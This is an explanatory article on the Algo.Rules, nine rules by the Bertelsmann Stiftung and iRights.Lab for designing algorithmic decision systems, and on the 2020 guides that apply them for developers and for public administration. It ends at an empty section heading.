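# The Algo.Rules implementation guides for developers, managers and public administration

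## The nine rules and the guides written to apply them

The Algo.Rules are nine rules for designing and using software that makes or prepares decisions about people. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation in Gütersloh, and iRights.Lab, a think tank in Berlin, published them in March 2019. In 2020 they added practical material in German: a guide for developers and their managers, a short paper for executives, and a guide for public administration.

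The rules came out of the project "Ethics of Algorithms", in which the Bertelsmann Stiftung had been publishing studies since 2017 on how automated decisions affect society. DWIH New York's *Bertelsmann Stiftung* (2019), a short profile of the project, lists its three aims: to inform the public, to base the debate on facts and to try out solutions. The Stiftung started work on the rules and commissioned iRights.Lab to manage it.

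### What counts as an algorithmic system

The project defines an algorithm as a precise set of instructions for solving a predefined problem. An algorithmic system is software that uses one or more algorithms to collect and analyse data and draw conclusions that help solve the problem. According to the project's website, Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, the software can learn its decision rules from data or follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. The definition therefore covers both a one-page scoring formula and a neural network, whether or not the product is called artificial intelligence.

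The definition also covers the socio-technical context, meaning everything around the code that shapes the system's effects: the goals, the data, how users read a result and what they then decide. In a talk, *Wir und die Algorithmen* (2020), Ralph Müller-Eiselt of the Stiftung illustrates this with a system that assigns patients to hospital beds. The hospital might want the fullest possible wards, the largest bills to insurers, the best care or a better reputation. Patients would fare differently under each goal, even if the code were flawless. Müller-Eiselt concluded that programmers and data scientists should not be the ones to set such goals. His slides also trace errors to several points in the process, including discriminatory goals, skewed training data and faulty implementation. A review of the program code alone would miss the first two.

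Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic acknowledge in the *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, Bertelsmann Stiftung's guide for developers, that it is hard to say where a context of this kind ends. They suggest working backwards from the goal and the effects by asking which parts of the code and its surroundings help to solve the problem, which influence the decision, what contributes to the intended and unintended effects, and through what process someone acts on the recommendation. For software that suggests police patrols, one of their examples, these questions lead from the crime statistics to the officers who plan the patrol.

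The documents differ slightly in how they treat a system's context. In the 2019 text, context matters when someone evaluates a system, whereas Puntschuh and Fetic counted it as part of the system itself in June 2020. In December 2020, they returned to something close to the 2019 wording in the glossary of the guide for public administration. Under all three versions, a team has to examine more than the code. The glossary also has a narrower term, "algorithmic assistance system", for software that supports people in their work or decisions.

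### The rules themselves

The headings below are those of the English edition of the Algo.Rules; the sentences after them are paraphrases.

1. Strengthen competency: everyone who develops, runs or decides on a system must understand how it works and what effects it may have.
2. Define responsibilities: a person or a legal entity must always answer for the effects of using the system, and may not shift that duty to the software, its users or affected people.
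3. Document goals and anticipated impact: before the system goes into use, the organisation must record and weigh what it wants from the system and what it expects to happen.
4. Guarantee security: the organisation must test the system's security before use and maintain it afterwards.
5. Provide labeling: people who deal with the system must be able to tell that an algorithm lies behind a decision or prediction.
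6. Ensure intelligibility: people must always be able to follow how the system arrives at its decisions.
7. Safeguard manageability: people must be able to control and change the system for as long as it is in use, and an organisation that cannot guarantee this should do without it.
8. Monitor impact: the organisation must regularly check what the system actually does, including whether it meets its goals and stays within the law.
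9. Establish complaint mechanisms: people must be able to get an explanation of a questionable decision, or one that infringes their rights, and to complain about it.

The English edition of the Algo.Rules loosely translates the German "Einsatz", meaning use, as "implementation", which a software team could easily take to mean the programming or the rollout. The difference matters to anyone applying the rules. In German, for example, rule 4 clearly requires an organisation to keep the system secure for as long as it runs.

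The drafters want organisations to treat the nine rules as one unit. The rules depend on each other. For example, a job applicant who does not know that software ranked the applications (rule 5) has little reason to complain about it (rule 9), and a complaint achieves nothing if nobody can change the system (rule 7). The drafters also want teams to build the rules in from the start of development, "by design", because by the time the product is finished, the organisation has already chosen its goals, data and model.

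All nine rules are about process, and the drafters call them "formal" rules. An organisation that follows them writes down its goals, names someone responsible and checks the results. The drafters deliberately left open which goals and values it ought to have. Carla Hustedt of the Stiftung presented this as an advantage in the launch post, reframe[Tech]'s *Algo.Rules* (2019) (reframe[Tech] is the Stiftung's current project on algorithms and the common good). She argued that because the rules contain no moral norms, they are to some degree universal and people can apply them in different cultures.

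That is slightly too strong, because the Algo.Rules do include moral commitments, if thin ones. The preamble starts from human rights, the explanation of rule 3 requires organisations to watch for discrimination and harm to the common good, and rule 7 contains an outright prohibition. But Hustedt is right about the larger point, since two employment agencies could follow every rule and still build systems based on opposite ideas of which jobseekers deserve a training place.

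The rules apply only to systems that significantly affect people's lives or society, directly or indirectly. They cover software that filters job applications, advises police or courts, or helps to diagnose disease. Hustedt said that car navigation systems and spell checkers need no such control, and the drafters address on the website whether the rules cover a pocket calculator. The stronger a system's possible influence, the more carefully an organisation should apply the rules. Both guides turn this into a rating called impact relevance, which a team works out at the start of a project.

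The rules are meant for a wide range of people, including researchers, data collectors, programmers, interface designers, executives, clients who commission a system, and employees who use one to make decisions. In December 2018, while the catalogue was still in draft, Hustedt compared it to the Hippocratic Oath and the Press Code for journalists in reframe[Tech]'s *All I want for christmas is a quality criteria catalogue for algorithms* (2018). The comparison is limited because each of those codes covers a single profession. Noëlle Rohde, who wrote one of the project's preparatory studies, had pointed out in reframe[Tech]'s *Quality Criteria for Algorithms* (2018) that the people who create algorithmic systems come from too many occupations for a uniform professional ethics to develop easily. Several international organisations had therefore attached their criteria to the process of creating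 a system, which all these people have in common. Rohde called this strategy encouraging, and the Algo.Rules follow it.

### Drafting and first publication

Work began with an expert workshop in May 2018. It built on two studies, Rohde's on existing catalogues of criteria and another on what makes codes of professional ethics succeed. The second study identified participation in the drafting as one of the most important factors, so the project chose an open process. Over the summer, 40 experts from politics, business, civil society and universities gave detailed feedback. A second workshop in the autumn dealt with implementation, and at the end of the year anyone could comment through an online survey.

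Hustedt put the number of participants at 400 in March 2019. Puntschuh and Fetic reported over 400 in June 2020 and about 500 in December. These totals don't measure how much each person contributed, since they count an expert who attended the workshops the same as a member of the public who filled in a survey. But if 400 people had taken part by the launch and the figure was still "over 400" fifteen months later, most of them helped with the rules and comparatively few with the guide for developers. That guide's imprint, which credits one workshop and consultations with developers and other experts, fits this reading.

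The best-supported date for the first publication of the rules is 7 March 2019, which appears on both the German and English texts and in the publisher's catalogue entry for the first edition, a seven-page PDF (Bertelsmann Stiftung, *Algo.Rules*, 2019). The project presented the rules at a press conference that month, and Hustedt's launch post followed on 14 March. The guide for public administration gives the date as 2018, and an April 2020 blog post by Hustedt and Fetic gives April 2019, but both look like slips. On 12 December 2018 Hustedt was still describing the catalogue as something the project was "currently developing". Most of the drafting took place in 2018, which may explain the earlier date.

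### From rules to guides

The explanatory text for Rule 6, "ensure intelligibility", obliges an organisation to publish information about the data, the models, the architecture and the possible effects in plain language, and to check whether a simpler system would do the job nearly as well. A team can agree with all of this and still not know which of the candidate models is too complex, whether the explanation has to satisfy the caseworker who uses the software or the applicant whose case it is, or how to find out whether either of them has understood it.

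In the guide for developers, Puntschuh and Fetic break the rule down into questions for teams to discuss. These include how much time and prior knowledge users and affected people have, which criteria enter into a decision and with what weight, and whether anyone regularly tests if outsiders understand the explanations. Teams still have to answer these questions themselves. Puntschuh and Fetic say they chose not to prescribe a detailed path because the right one depends on the project, the people and the resources.

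The Stiftung knew about this problem before the Algo.Rules existed. Rohde's study covered three earlier catalogues: the FAT/ML group's principles on accountable algorithms, the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI Principles, and the principles of the US public policy council of the ACM, the computing society. Rohde found that few of their criteria dealt directly with ethical questions, that none of the three called for bans on inappropriate uses, and that none showed how to put the criteria into practice. The Algo.Rules only partly address these gaps. Rule 7 goes some way towards a ban, but the drafters made the rules formal rather than adding ethical content. They also left implementation for later, although they say on the website that many other catalogues failed because they neglected it.

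A year after the launch, Hustedt and Fetic conceded in reframe[Tech]'s *From principles to practice* (2020) that they now faced the same difficulty as everyone else. The post introduced a working paper of the same name by Hallensleben (2020) and colleagues, a group that the Stiftung had set up with the German standards organisation VDE. As one attempt at a remedy, the paper proposed a label for AI systems, modelled on the EU's energy label for household appliances, with separate ratings for six values such as transparency and justice. To rate a system, an assessor would break each value down into criteria, then indicators, and finally things that someone can observe. Nobody had yet tried the scheme in practice, and it would mainly help people who compare, buy or regulate systems. The guides were meant to advise teams in the middle of building a system on what to do next.

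| Publication | Date | Authors or publishers | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algo.Rules | 7 March 2019 | Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab | Everyone with a significant influence on an algorithmic system |
| *From principles to practice* | 2 April 2020 | Hallensleben and colleagues | Policymakers, regulators, standards bodies |
| Developers' guide (*Praxisleitfaden*) | June 2020 | Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic | Developers and their managers |
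| Executives' paper (*Impulspapier*) | Mid-2020 | Bertelsmann Stiftung and iRights.Lab | Executives of organisations that build or use systems |
| Administration guide (*Handreichung*) | December 2020 | Michael Puntschuh and Lajla Fetic | Public-sector staff and the firms that supply or advise them |

iRights.Lab's web page for the developers' guide, Puntschuh and Fetic (2020), *Algo.Rules*, gives the date as December 2020, but the document's imprint and the project's website give June. The editors named on the iRights.Lab page are those in the imprint of the administration guide, so whoever compiled the page probably mixed up the two publications. The date of the executives' paper, on how responsibility divides between organisations that build systems and organisations that use them, is less clear. The developers' guide describes it as forthcoming in the introduction but as already published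 in the imprint.

The administration guide, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Handreichung für die digitale Verwaltung* (2020), was planned for August but came out later. The drafters turned to the public sector because some of the most disputed systems operate there, citing predictive policing, the automatic processing of welfare applications and the sorting of unemployed people. Puntschuh and Fetic analysed case studies, surveyed what public bodies needed and consulted their staff. They organised the guide by role and project phase instead of by the nine rules, and it is about twice as long as the developers' guide.

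Both guides are free and licensed under Creative Commons CC BY-SA 3.0. Any company or authority may copy, shorten or rewrite the text for its own use if it credits the source, marks its changes and publishes adapted versions only under the same licence. The licence does not cover the administration guide's illustrations of the rules.

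## June 2020: the guide for developers and their managers

Puntschuh and Fetic open the 27-page developers' guide with reasons for applying the Algo.Rules and a suggested way of working. They then explain how to rate a system's impact and go through the nine rules one by one.

### Why a company should apply the rules

Puntschuh and Fetic assume that companies have a responsibility to society. They add six reasons to apply the rules that benefit the organisations building or using a system. A team that applies the rules from the start avoids expensive mistakes. Systems work better when people understand them, and regular checks catch errors early. Customers prefer products that follow ethical principles, users and affected people accept these products more readily, and developers want to work for employers with ethical standards.

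The first three reasons follow fairly directly from what the rules require. The other three are claims about how people behave, and only the one about developers includes figures. Puntschuh and Fetic write that about 60% of developers in AI doubt whether their products are harmless, that 27% resign because of this, and that 78% therefore want practical help thinking about the social effects of their work.

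The numbers come from a survey for Doteveryone, a London think tank that promoted responsible technology. Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, report the answers of 1,010 people in technology jobs in the UK, whom the polling firm Ipsos MORI questioned online in February and March 2019. All three numbers are there, but they describe three different groups:

- 59% of the respondents working in AI had at some point seen a decision about the design, creation or marketing of a technology that they felt could harm people or society. That is a past experience, possibly in an earlier job, and not a doubt about the product they are working on now.
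- 27% of the AI workers with such an experience left their company as a result. They make up 16% of everyone in AI.
- 78% of all the tech workers, whether in AI or not, wanted practical methods, workshops and resources.

"Developers" is also a loose description, since the survey covered product managers and user researchers too. The 27% is based on very few people, because only 53 respondents in the whole sample had left a job over such a decision, and only some of them were AI workers.

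Still, the survey shows demand for something like the guide. Respondents mostly relied on their own moral compass, conversations with colleagues and internet searches to judge the consequences of their work, and 81% of those in AI wanted more opportunity to assess them. But when Miller and Coldicutt asked what would best ensure that companies avoid harm, the largest group chose government regulation and only 2% chose a voluntary commitment, which is what the Algo.Rules are. People in AI put company policies first, so the guide probably has its best chance with them if their employer adopts it as internal policy.

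### Rating a system's impact

Puntschuh and Fetic recommend that a team rating a system's impact relevance first establish the socio-technical context and identify everyone the system affects, directly or indirectly. The team should involve some of these people and outside experts, especially social scientists. It should then discuss four questions about potential harm, three about how much affected people depend on the system, and two about the consequences for the design.

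Puntschuh and Fetic mention software that filters job applications, but do not apply the questions to it. Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications a year. The software scores each one by how closely it resembles the applications of people the company has hired, and automatically rejects the lower half. Recruiters read the rest. For comparison, the right-hand column shows the guide's own example of a low-impact system, automated cooling, which is assumed here to cool an office building.

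| Question | Application filter | Automated cooling |
|---|---|---|
| How badly could the system affect fundamental rights, equality and justice, including through errors? | Seriously: it could cost people a job because of their age, sex or origin | Hardly: a fault makes the rooms too warm |
| How many people does it affect? | 4,000 a year, and more if other employers buy it | Everyone in the building |
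| Is there a risk to society as a whole? | Yes, if many employers use it and the same people fail everywhere | Almost none |
| How likely is the harm? | Likely, if past hiring was biased | Faults will happen, but rarely hurt anyone |
| Does a person check the result before it takes effect? | Not for the rejected half | No |
| Can people avoid the system without a disadvantage? | No, because they would have to give up the job | Partly, by opening a window |
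| Can the organisation reverse the decision and repair the damage? | Only until it fills the post | Yes, within hours |
| What requirements follow for the design? | All nine rules, applied thoroughly | Ordinary security and a contact for faults |
| Which measures come first? | Recruiters read a sample of the rejected applications and compare rejection rates by sex and age | A manual switch |

Puntschuh and Fetic leave it to the team to weigh the answers against each other rather than simply add them up. Nobody checks the cooling system's decisions either, and it affects everyone in the building, but its rating is clearly low because so little can go wrong.

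The likelihood of harm is probably the hardest thing to estimate before anyone has used the system. In a paper on recruiting software, the Bertelsmann Stiftung lists data, programming, goals and manner of use as possible sources of discriminatory patterns. The filter's developers can examine the first three in advance, but they can't know whether recruiters will treat the score as a rough hint or as a final decision.

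The rating also depends on how the code is used. If the filter only sorted the applications and recruiters read all of them, the answers on human checks and reversibility would be much better. A cooling system for a vaccine store would need a much stricter rating than one for an office.

### The risk matrix behind the questions

The questions come from *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse* (Krafft and Zweig, 2019), a proposal for regulation that two computer scientists in Kaiserslautern wrote for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. It places each system on a chart with two axes. The horizontal axis is the harm that wrong judgements could do, defined as the total harm to individuals plus any further harm to society. The vertical axis is the possibility of re-evaluation, meaning whether someone can get a second assessment. For example,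 a shopper who dislikes one site's recommendations can go to another, while a taxpayer can't choose another tax office but can object and have a human official look at the case again. Risk is lowest in the top left corner, with little harm and easy re-evaluation, and highest in the bottom right.

Krafft and Zweig divide the chart into five classes, each with fixed duties. A system in a higher class must also meet the duties of the classes below it.

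- Class 0 has no standing duties, and an investigation takes place only if someone suspects harm. Their example is personalised advertising for clothes.
- In class 1, operators must name their learning method and their quality measure (the statistic by which they judge the system's results), describe the system's role in the decision, and let outsiders test how outputs change with inputs. Google's search engine belongs here as long as it hardly personalises its results.
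- In class 2, operators must also disclose what kinds of data they use, and supervisors must be able to recalculate the quality figures. Personalised job advertisements are the example, because they might show some jobs only to young people.
- In class 3, supervisors also get the training data and access to the learning process, and operators may use only explainable methods. An example is software that decides who sees which election advertisement.
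- In class 4, operators should not use learning systems at all, unless a large enough overall benefit provably outweighs the risk.

Krafft, Zweig and König's later version of the matrix, in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, puts a company's software for selecting applicants in class 2. They consider the potential harm unacceptable but not "existentially severe". They also count complete automation as a risk factor, so the filter in the example might belong in a higher class.

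Puntschuh and Fetic changed the matrix in three ways. One was to rename the second axis from re-evaluation to dependence. Hallensleben and colleagues had already used the term in their April 2020 paper on measuring AI ethics, which has an axis for "dependence on the decision" (Bertelsmann Stiftung, 2020). The axis also changed in substance. Krafft and Zweig give a lot of weight to competition between providers, and would ask whether a rejected applicant can turn to employers with different software. The guide has no question about competition.

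The guide also puts the likelihood of harm on the first axis, together with its severity. A team can therefore count the same safeguard twice. For example, a recruiter who reads every rejection makes harm less likely and applicants less dependent on the software.

The third change matters most: Puntschuh and Fetic left out the classes and their duties.

### The nine chapters

Each rule has a two-page chapter with the text of the rule, then an explanation, a list of success factors, a checklist and, in most cases, links to research and tools. The checklist entries have boxes to tick, but many are open questions, such as "What are possible conflicts between goals?" (a translation), presumably so that teams discuss them before ticking the box.

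In the chapter on responsibility, Puntschuh and Fetic distinguish the duty to design a system well from legal liability, which usually arises only after something has gone wrong. They describe several ways to assign the design duty. A company can appoint one person to oversee the whole project, with a say in every design decision and the management's authority to exercise it. It can use staged sign-off, where one person is responsible for each step until the next person accepts the work. Or it can spread responsibility along a chain or by role. Whichever it chooses, it should name a contact whom outsiders can find, and hold suppliers and subcontractors to their share of the responsibility.

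Puntschuh and Fetic don't say which arrangement suits which project, though the choice could matter a lot. With staged sign-off, one person might confirm that the filter's hiring records are complete and another that the model predicts past decisions accurately. Both would be right, but neither would have asked whether the past decisions were fair. A single accountable person is more likely to notice that gap but may not understand every part of a large project well enough.

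To make a system intelligible to users and affected people, a team has three options, which it can combine:

- It can choose a simple model with fixed, understandable criteria, such as points for qualifications and experience.
- It can explain in general terms how the system works and what it cannot do.
- It can explain a single decision afterwards.

Puntschuh and Fetic link to several technical methods for explaining single decisions. LIME makes small changes to one case, records how the system's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to estimate which factors mattered. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as the software passing an application if the candidate had had two more years of experience. An applicant can do more with the counterfactual than with a list of weights. But the counterfactual does not show that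 two more years of experience is a sensible requirement, and LIME only describes how the model behaves close to the case it explains.

Rule 6 favours simpler systems, but Krafft and Zweig are stricter where the risk is high. In class 3 they would allow methods such as linear regression and single decision trees. They thought the decisions of neural networks could not be explained, given the research at the time. A team following the guide may still use a neural network and add an explanation afterwards.

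Manageability requires that people can adjust the system when its goals change, or at least replace the components they cannot adjust, and that they can switch it off at any time. Puntschuh and Fetic treat switching off as an organisational problem as much as a technical one. They ask which signs would show that the system must be switched off, who decides, whom this would hurt, what takes over and how users and affected people find out. If the company in the example had to stop its filter during a recruitment round, it would need enough recruiters to read 2,000 more applications a year. Otherwise, it would be under pressure to leave a faulty system running.

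Oddly, this chapter's checklist has no question about whether the team has reached the point where rule 7 prohibits using the system. The closest question is in the chapter on goals, where teams consider whether an algorithmic system is the right means. The prohibition is also narrower than class 4 of the matrix. It covers only systems that people cannot control, whereas Krafft and colleagues would rule out some systems because the stakes are too high, even where safeguards are possible.

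The other six chapters are easier to summarise:

- On competency, teams look for gaps in their knowledge, particularly the social, ethical and legal knowledge that developers' training tends to neglect.
- On goals, they also record the results that the system should avoid, and assess the consequences for different groups of people.
- On security, they test the system in a protected environment, look for weaknesses throughout its use and plan for an emergency shutdown.
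- On labelling, they connect the label directly to an explanation of the system and a way to complain.
- On monitoring, they set measures of quality, combine technical tests with methods from social science, and let outside auditors examine the system without exposing trade secrets.
- On complaints, they make it easy for individuals, groups and advocacy organisations to object, and use the complaints to prevent the same error in future.

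### No thresholds, and a start with "quick wins"

A team can work through the guide without finding out whether it has done enough, because the guide has no scores and no cut-off between low and high impact relevance. The rules call for records, such as a documented impact assessment, but Puntschuh and Fetic don't specify what a record has to contain. Two teams could therefore both follow the guide and still rate the same application filter differently, for example because only one of them counts a recruiter's quick look at the rejections as human control.

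The lack of cut-offs is easier to defend. Krafft and Zweig set no numerical thresholds either. They admit that people with different points of view will place a system differently, and suggest a workshop in which all the important parties try to agree. Krafft and colleagues argue that hard boundaries would be inappropriate in a risk matrix, because how much risk to accept is a question of social values. But in their scheme the class has consequences, so an operator in class 2 knows what to disclose, while a team using the guide that arrives at a high impact relevance knows only that it should be thorough. The guide does link to a procedure for calculating a system's potential effect on people's participation in society.

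The advice on where to begin makes this worse. Puntschuh and Fetic suggest looking for "quick wins" and picking a rule that suits the project, perhaps because the team lacks a certain competence or because that rule is the easiest to picture in practice. The easiest measure is often not the most urgent. The company with the filter could begin with a glossary of technical terms, as suggested under rule 1, while the software went on rejecting 2,000 people a year unseen. By contrast, the last question on impact relevance is which measures should have priority. Puntschuh and Fetic also tell teams to assume that their system will have faults, to plan further steps after the first one, and to keep all nine rules in view. A team that follows this advice will do more than write a glossary, but nothing in the guide compels a team to follow it.

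They reply that the right path depends on the case, and that the guide is an invitation to think and discuss. This is a good reason to leave the methods open, since a start-up with five employees can't work like a large software company, but a weaker reason to set no minimum requirements. They could have asked every team with a high rating, whatever its methods, to write down its answers and have someone outside the project read them. That would have taken little effort and given a customer or a works council something to check.

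### What managers have to do

Developers mostly follow instructions. As Puntschuh and Fetic point out, superiors and clients decide on a system's goals, where it will operate and how much time and money to spend on it. The guide has no separate chapter for managers, but much of its advice depends on them. They have to make room for training and discussion, plan early for the impact assessment, give the accountable person real authority, and provide the people in charge of adjusting and switching off the system with the necessary expertise and resources. They should also discuss goals and possible conflicts with clients, and examine the financial and institutional incentives behind those goals.

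The question about incentives is a good one, because 23% of people in AI in the Doteveryone survey named their company's focus on revenue and growth as the greatest barrier to considering consequences. Miller and Coldicutt also found that senior managers and executives were more than twice as likely as junior staff to have seen a decision they thought could do harm, so a guide only for developers would have missed the people most likely to see such decisions. Of these senior managers and executives, 74% wanted more opportunity to assess the effects of their products.

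The success factors in every chapter are for organisations that develop systems, but some duties fall on the organisations that use them. Under rule 9, for example, the employer who runs the application filter must give applicants a way to complain, even if another company wrote the software. The executives' paper covers this division of duties, which Puntschuh and Fetic call "interlocked responsibility" (translated) in the developers' guide. They describe the paper as a further aid to applying the rules.

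## December 2020: the guide for public administration

Puntschuh and Fetic spread the nine rules over the life of a public-sector software project, from the first idea to a possible shutdown. They divide the project into three phases with 22 steps, and for each step they give a checklist and name the people who should do the work.

### Why the state got its own guide

In the Bertelsmann Stiftung guide, Puntschuh and Fetic give several reasons for treating the public sector separately. The state has to protect basic rights and freedoms, and its decisions can change people's lives considerably, so it owes them particular care. Citizens also expect more of an authority than of a company. They want it to act openly, follow fair procedures and let them object to its decisions. Companies may also follow the example of public bodies that design software for the common good. Puntschuh and Fetic also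 cite acceptance among employees and better results, but these reasons would apply equally to companies.

The first two reasons are the strongest, since people can rarely avoid an authority's software by going elsewhere. The argument that authorities set an example for companies is weaker, since Puntschuh and Fetic name no company that has copied a public body. Authorities probably have more influence as customers, because a supplier that wants the contract has to meet the conditions in the tender.

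The guide draws on case studies of AMAS, an Austrian system that estimates jobseekers' chances; SKALA, a crime-forecasting system of the police in North Rhine-Westphalia; and Bobbi, a chatbot in Berlin. For the case studies, Puntschuh and Fetic also questioned experts and interviewed people responsible for the systems. They don't publish the results of their survey of public bodies or the number of respondents, so readers can't tell which measures address needs that officials reported. They also don't mention consulting jobseekers or other affected people.

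### Eleven roles

The roles are ideal types. One person can hold several of them, and a whole department or an outside company can hold one.

**Planning**

- Decision-makers head a department or authority. They allocate time, money and staff, accept the finished system and usually bear overall responsibility.
- Planners, such as heads of section, identify the need, set the goals and plan the later use.
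- Coordinators, such as desk officers, turn the goals into specifications and make sure that the others carry them out.

**Development**

- Project agencies stand between the authority and the developers. They decide on the terms of the contract and accept the work. The IT service provider of a German state could do this.
- Developers build the model and write the software.
- Technical implementers connect the system to existing data and software, and design what users see.

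**Use**

- Deployers fit the system into the authority's working routine and supervise its proper use.
- Users work with the system directly. They are often caseworkers, but a chatbot's users are the citizens themselves.
- Affected people are those whose interests or basic rights the system touches. Advocacy groups can represent them.
- Supporters contribute research, analysis or advice.
- Evaluators are outside bodies, such as supervisory authorities or civil society organisations, that examine the system's effects, sometimes without the deployers' agreement.

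For every step, Puntschuh and Fetic list which roles shape it and which take part. Planners shape the first step, on needs and goals, while decision-makers, deployers and supporters take part. The lists show coordinators whom to invite and heads of department which steps need their attention. Teams using the developers' guide had to work out this division themselves.

In *Why an AI needs rules* (2021), an article on the insurer ERGO's website, Julia Gundlach, a project manager at the Stiftung, said the eleven roles make it particularly obvious that responsibility must be clearly assigned. She thinks an authority should do this early. The guide only partly helps it do so. *Wer ist schuld, wenn Algorithmen irren?* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2022) lists two 2020 works by Puntschuh and Fetic among the guides that give an excellent overview of the problems but treat responsibility only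 marginally.

That sounds harsh for a guide that assigns roles to every step, but the assignments still allow what Adensamer and colleagues call the problem of many hands, where a group is responsible together but nobody can say which member answers for what. In 18 of the 22 steps, two or more roles share the shaping, and Puntschuh and Fetic don't say which of them makes the final decision.

Coordinators also help to shape 15 steps, while decision-makers shape only two, the choice of how to develop the system and its announcement to the public. Much of the work could therefore fall to a desk officer who controls neither the budget nor the staff. Adensamer and colleagues hold that nobody should be responsible for more than they have the practical power to decide. By that standard, an authority still has to write down what its coordinator may decide alone and when a superior must step in. Adensamer's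 group developed a digital tool, VerA, with the Vienna Chamber of Labour to help organisations find such gaps.

### Planning

Planners start by defining the problem the system should solve and explaining how its goals serve the common good. They also write down non-goals, which are results the system must avoid, and any red lines. For a chatbot that advises on benefits, a non-goal might be people with valid claims giving up because of a wrong answer, and a red line might be letting fraud investigators see the conversations.

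These entries can change later decisions. The non-goal would require the team to find out why people enquired but didn't apply, when it might otherwise count every such case as work saved. Puntschuh and Fetic also want planners to consult bodies such as anti-discrimination offices at this point, while goals are still easy to change.

In the second step, the team estimates the system's effects and its impact relevance, much as in the developers' guide. One difference is that human checks and reversibility are now possible requirements that follow from the rating, rather than factors that help determine it.

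The third step is to identify and involve everyone with a stake in the system. This includes affected people, future users, data protection and equality officers, the staff council, and organisations that have built something similar. Planners record how strongly the system affects each of them and decide whether they will take part in decisions, in individual development steps or only in discussions. The authority therefore has to state openly how much influence it is offering.

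However, the guide does not guarantee affected people any influence. They shape none of the 22 steps. Puntschuh and Fetic name them as participants in four, on training, communication, monitoring and complaints, all in the use phase. Before that, they are included only in the impact estimate, in which everyone takes part. They are missing from the lists for setting goals, choosing requirements and testing prototypes, and even from the list for the step on involving them. An authority that followed the lists literally would hear most from jobseekers or benefit claimants after the system was already running.

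In the other two planning steps, the team prepares the project for approval. It checks that the plan complies with data protection, anti-discrimination and transparency law, and looks for political strategies that support the project, such as the German government's AI strategy, to win over superiors. It then sketches the system, including the data, the acceptable error rate and the people in charge. At this point it can also rule out a technology, such as neural networks, if nobody could understand or control the result well enough.

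### Three ways to develop a system

The development phase begins with a choice between building the system in-house, buying it, and funding others to build it. Puntschuh and Fetic list several advantages and drawbacks of each; the table shows the most important.

| Path | Who builds the system | Main advantage | Main drawback | Where the requirements go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house development | The authority's own developers | Knowledge stays in the authority | A lot of effort at the start, to build up skills | Internal guideline or project file |
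| Procurement | An outside IT company, steered by the authority | Outside expertise and a choice of suppliers | Dependence on private companies | Tender, criteria for judging bids, framework contract |
| Grant funding | An outside IT company, with only indirect steering | An open call can attract new participants and ideas | Little chance to intervene during development | Funding call with conditions of admission |

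Puntschuh and Fetic don't recommend a particular path or connect the choice to impact relevance, although the connection seems important. Much of their later advice assumes that the authority can meet the developers regularly, test prototypes and change course. An authority that only funds a project has little power to do this, so grants look like a poor choice for a system that will influence who gets benefits. In-house development gives the authority the most control, but its developers may share its blind spots unless it brings in outsiders.

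### Goal requirements and implementation requirements

Next, coordinators and planners put the ethical requirements in writing. They can word each one as a goal and leave the method to the developers, or specify how the developers must implement it. Puntschuh and Fetic give examples of both for eight of the nine rules. Five of them, slightly shortened, are:

| Rule | Goal requirement | Implementation requirement |
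|---|---|---|
| Competency | People must learn how the system works | At least three workshops each for managers, deployers and other employees |
| Intelligibility | Deployers and users must know why the system gave a result | A simple explanation of the most important factors with every decision, and an introduction for deployers |
| Manageability | It must be possible to adapt the system and switch it off during use | An input form for corrections, and a plan for making decisions during a shutdown |
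| Monitoring | Developers should continuously check the system's effects | A report every quarter on the effects on deployers, users, affected people and society |
| Complaints | Users and affected people must have easy access to complaint mechanisms | A right to contest a result and have a person review it |

An implementation requirement is more binding than a goal and easier to check, but it may exclude a better solution that the authority hasn't thought of. When the supplier delivers the system, anyone can see whether an explanation appears with every decision, while finding out whether users know why they got a result takes a test with real people. But a supplier can satisfy the implementation requirement with an explanation that nobody understands, so for important points it makes sense to write down both the requirement and the goal, and to test whether the goal is met.

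Authorities should not copy the examples unchanged. The intelligibility goal covers deployers and users but not affected people, even though the guide's glossary includes them. In a welfare system, a supplier could meet this goal by explaining the result to the caseworker and telling the claimant nothing. The examples also conflict over who monitors the effects. The example for monitoring gives the task to the developers, but the implementation requirement for responsibility gives it to the deployer. If an authority used both, two bodies would be responsible for the same task, and each might rely on the other to do it.

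Only the rule on documenting goals and expected impact has no example, perhaps because the authority has to document these itself before it hires anyone.

### Three rules as tender clauses

The following clauses show how a city might apply this advice when it buys a chatbot to advise residents on housing benefit. The clauses and their numbers are invented and do not come from the guide. Each clause states the goal, then the implementation.

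- **Provide labeling.** Users must always know that they are dealing with software. The chatbot shall display a notice in plain language before its first answer and repeat it after every ten answers. It shall also announce when a member of staff takes over the conversation.
- **Ensure intelligibility.** Users must understand why they received an answer and what the chatbot cannot decide. With every answer about a possible claim, the chatbot shall list the details it relied on, link to the official rules and point out that only the benefits office decides on applications. Before the city accepts the system, 20 residents without specialist knowledge shall test it, and at least 16 must be able to explain their answer correctly.
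- **Establish complaint mechanisms.** Users must be able to contest an answer easily, with or without giving their name. Every answer shall have a button for this. The contractor shall send the complaint and the conversation to the benefits office within one working day, and correct any error that the office confirms within two.

The last clause only works if someone at the benefits office reads the complaints. A tender binds the contractor, so the city would need an internal rule for its own staff and enough working hours for them to follow it. Bidders would also add the cost of the test with 20 residents to their offers. But without the test, the city would have to rely on the supplier's claim that people understand the answers.

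### From prototype to finished system

The remaining five development steps begin with the choice of developers. Coordinators and planners look at whether candidates have worked on similar projects, follow their own ethical guidelines and have diverse teams. They can also consider public commitments on a company's website, though these are easy to make and are weak evidence of how it works. The authority should inform the chosen developers about vulnerable groups and the risks of discrimination in the field.

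During programming, Puntschuh and Fetic recommend an agile process, in which developers quickly produce a prototype and then improve it in short rounds with the people who will use it. The team regularly compares the system with its goals and expected effects. If something goes wrong, the team considers whether to refocus the project or end it early. This is a useful time to ask, because the authority has already spent money but nobody depends on the system yet. Oddly, decision-makers, who control that money, neither shape this step nor take part in it.

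Developers also have to create the technical basis for later requirements, such as an understandable model, labels on the results and a way to correct errors. Together with the coordinators, they document the data, tests, meetings and decisions, and publish the basic information, including the cost. Coordinators also discuss with employees how their work will change, and warn them that the new system may require extra effort at first.

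### Putting the system into use

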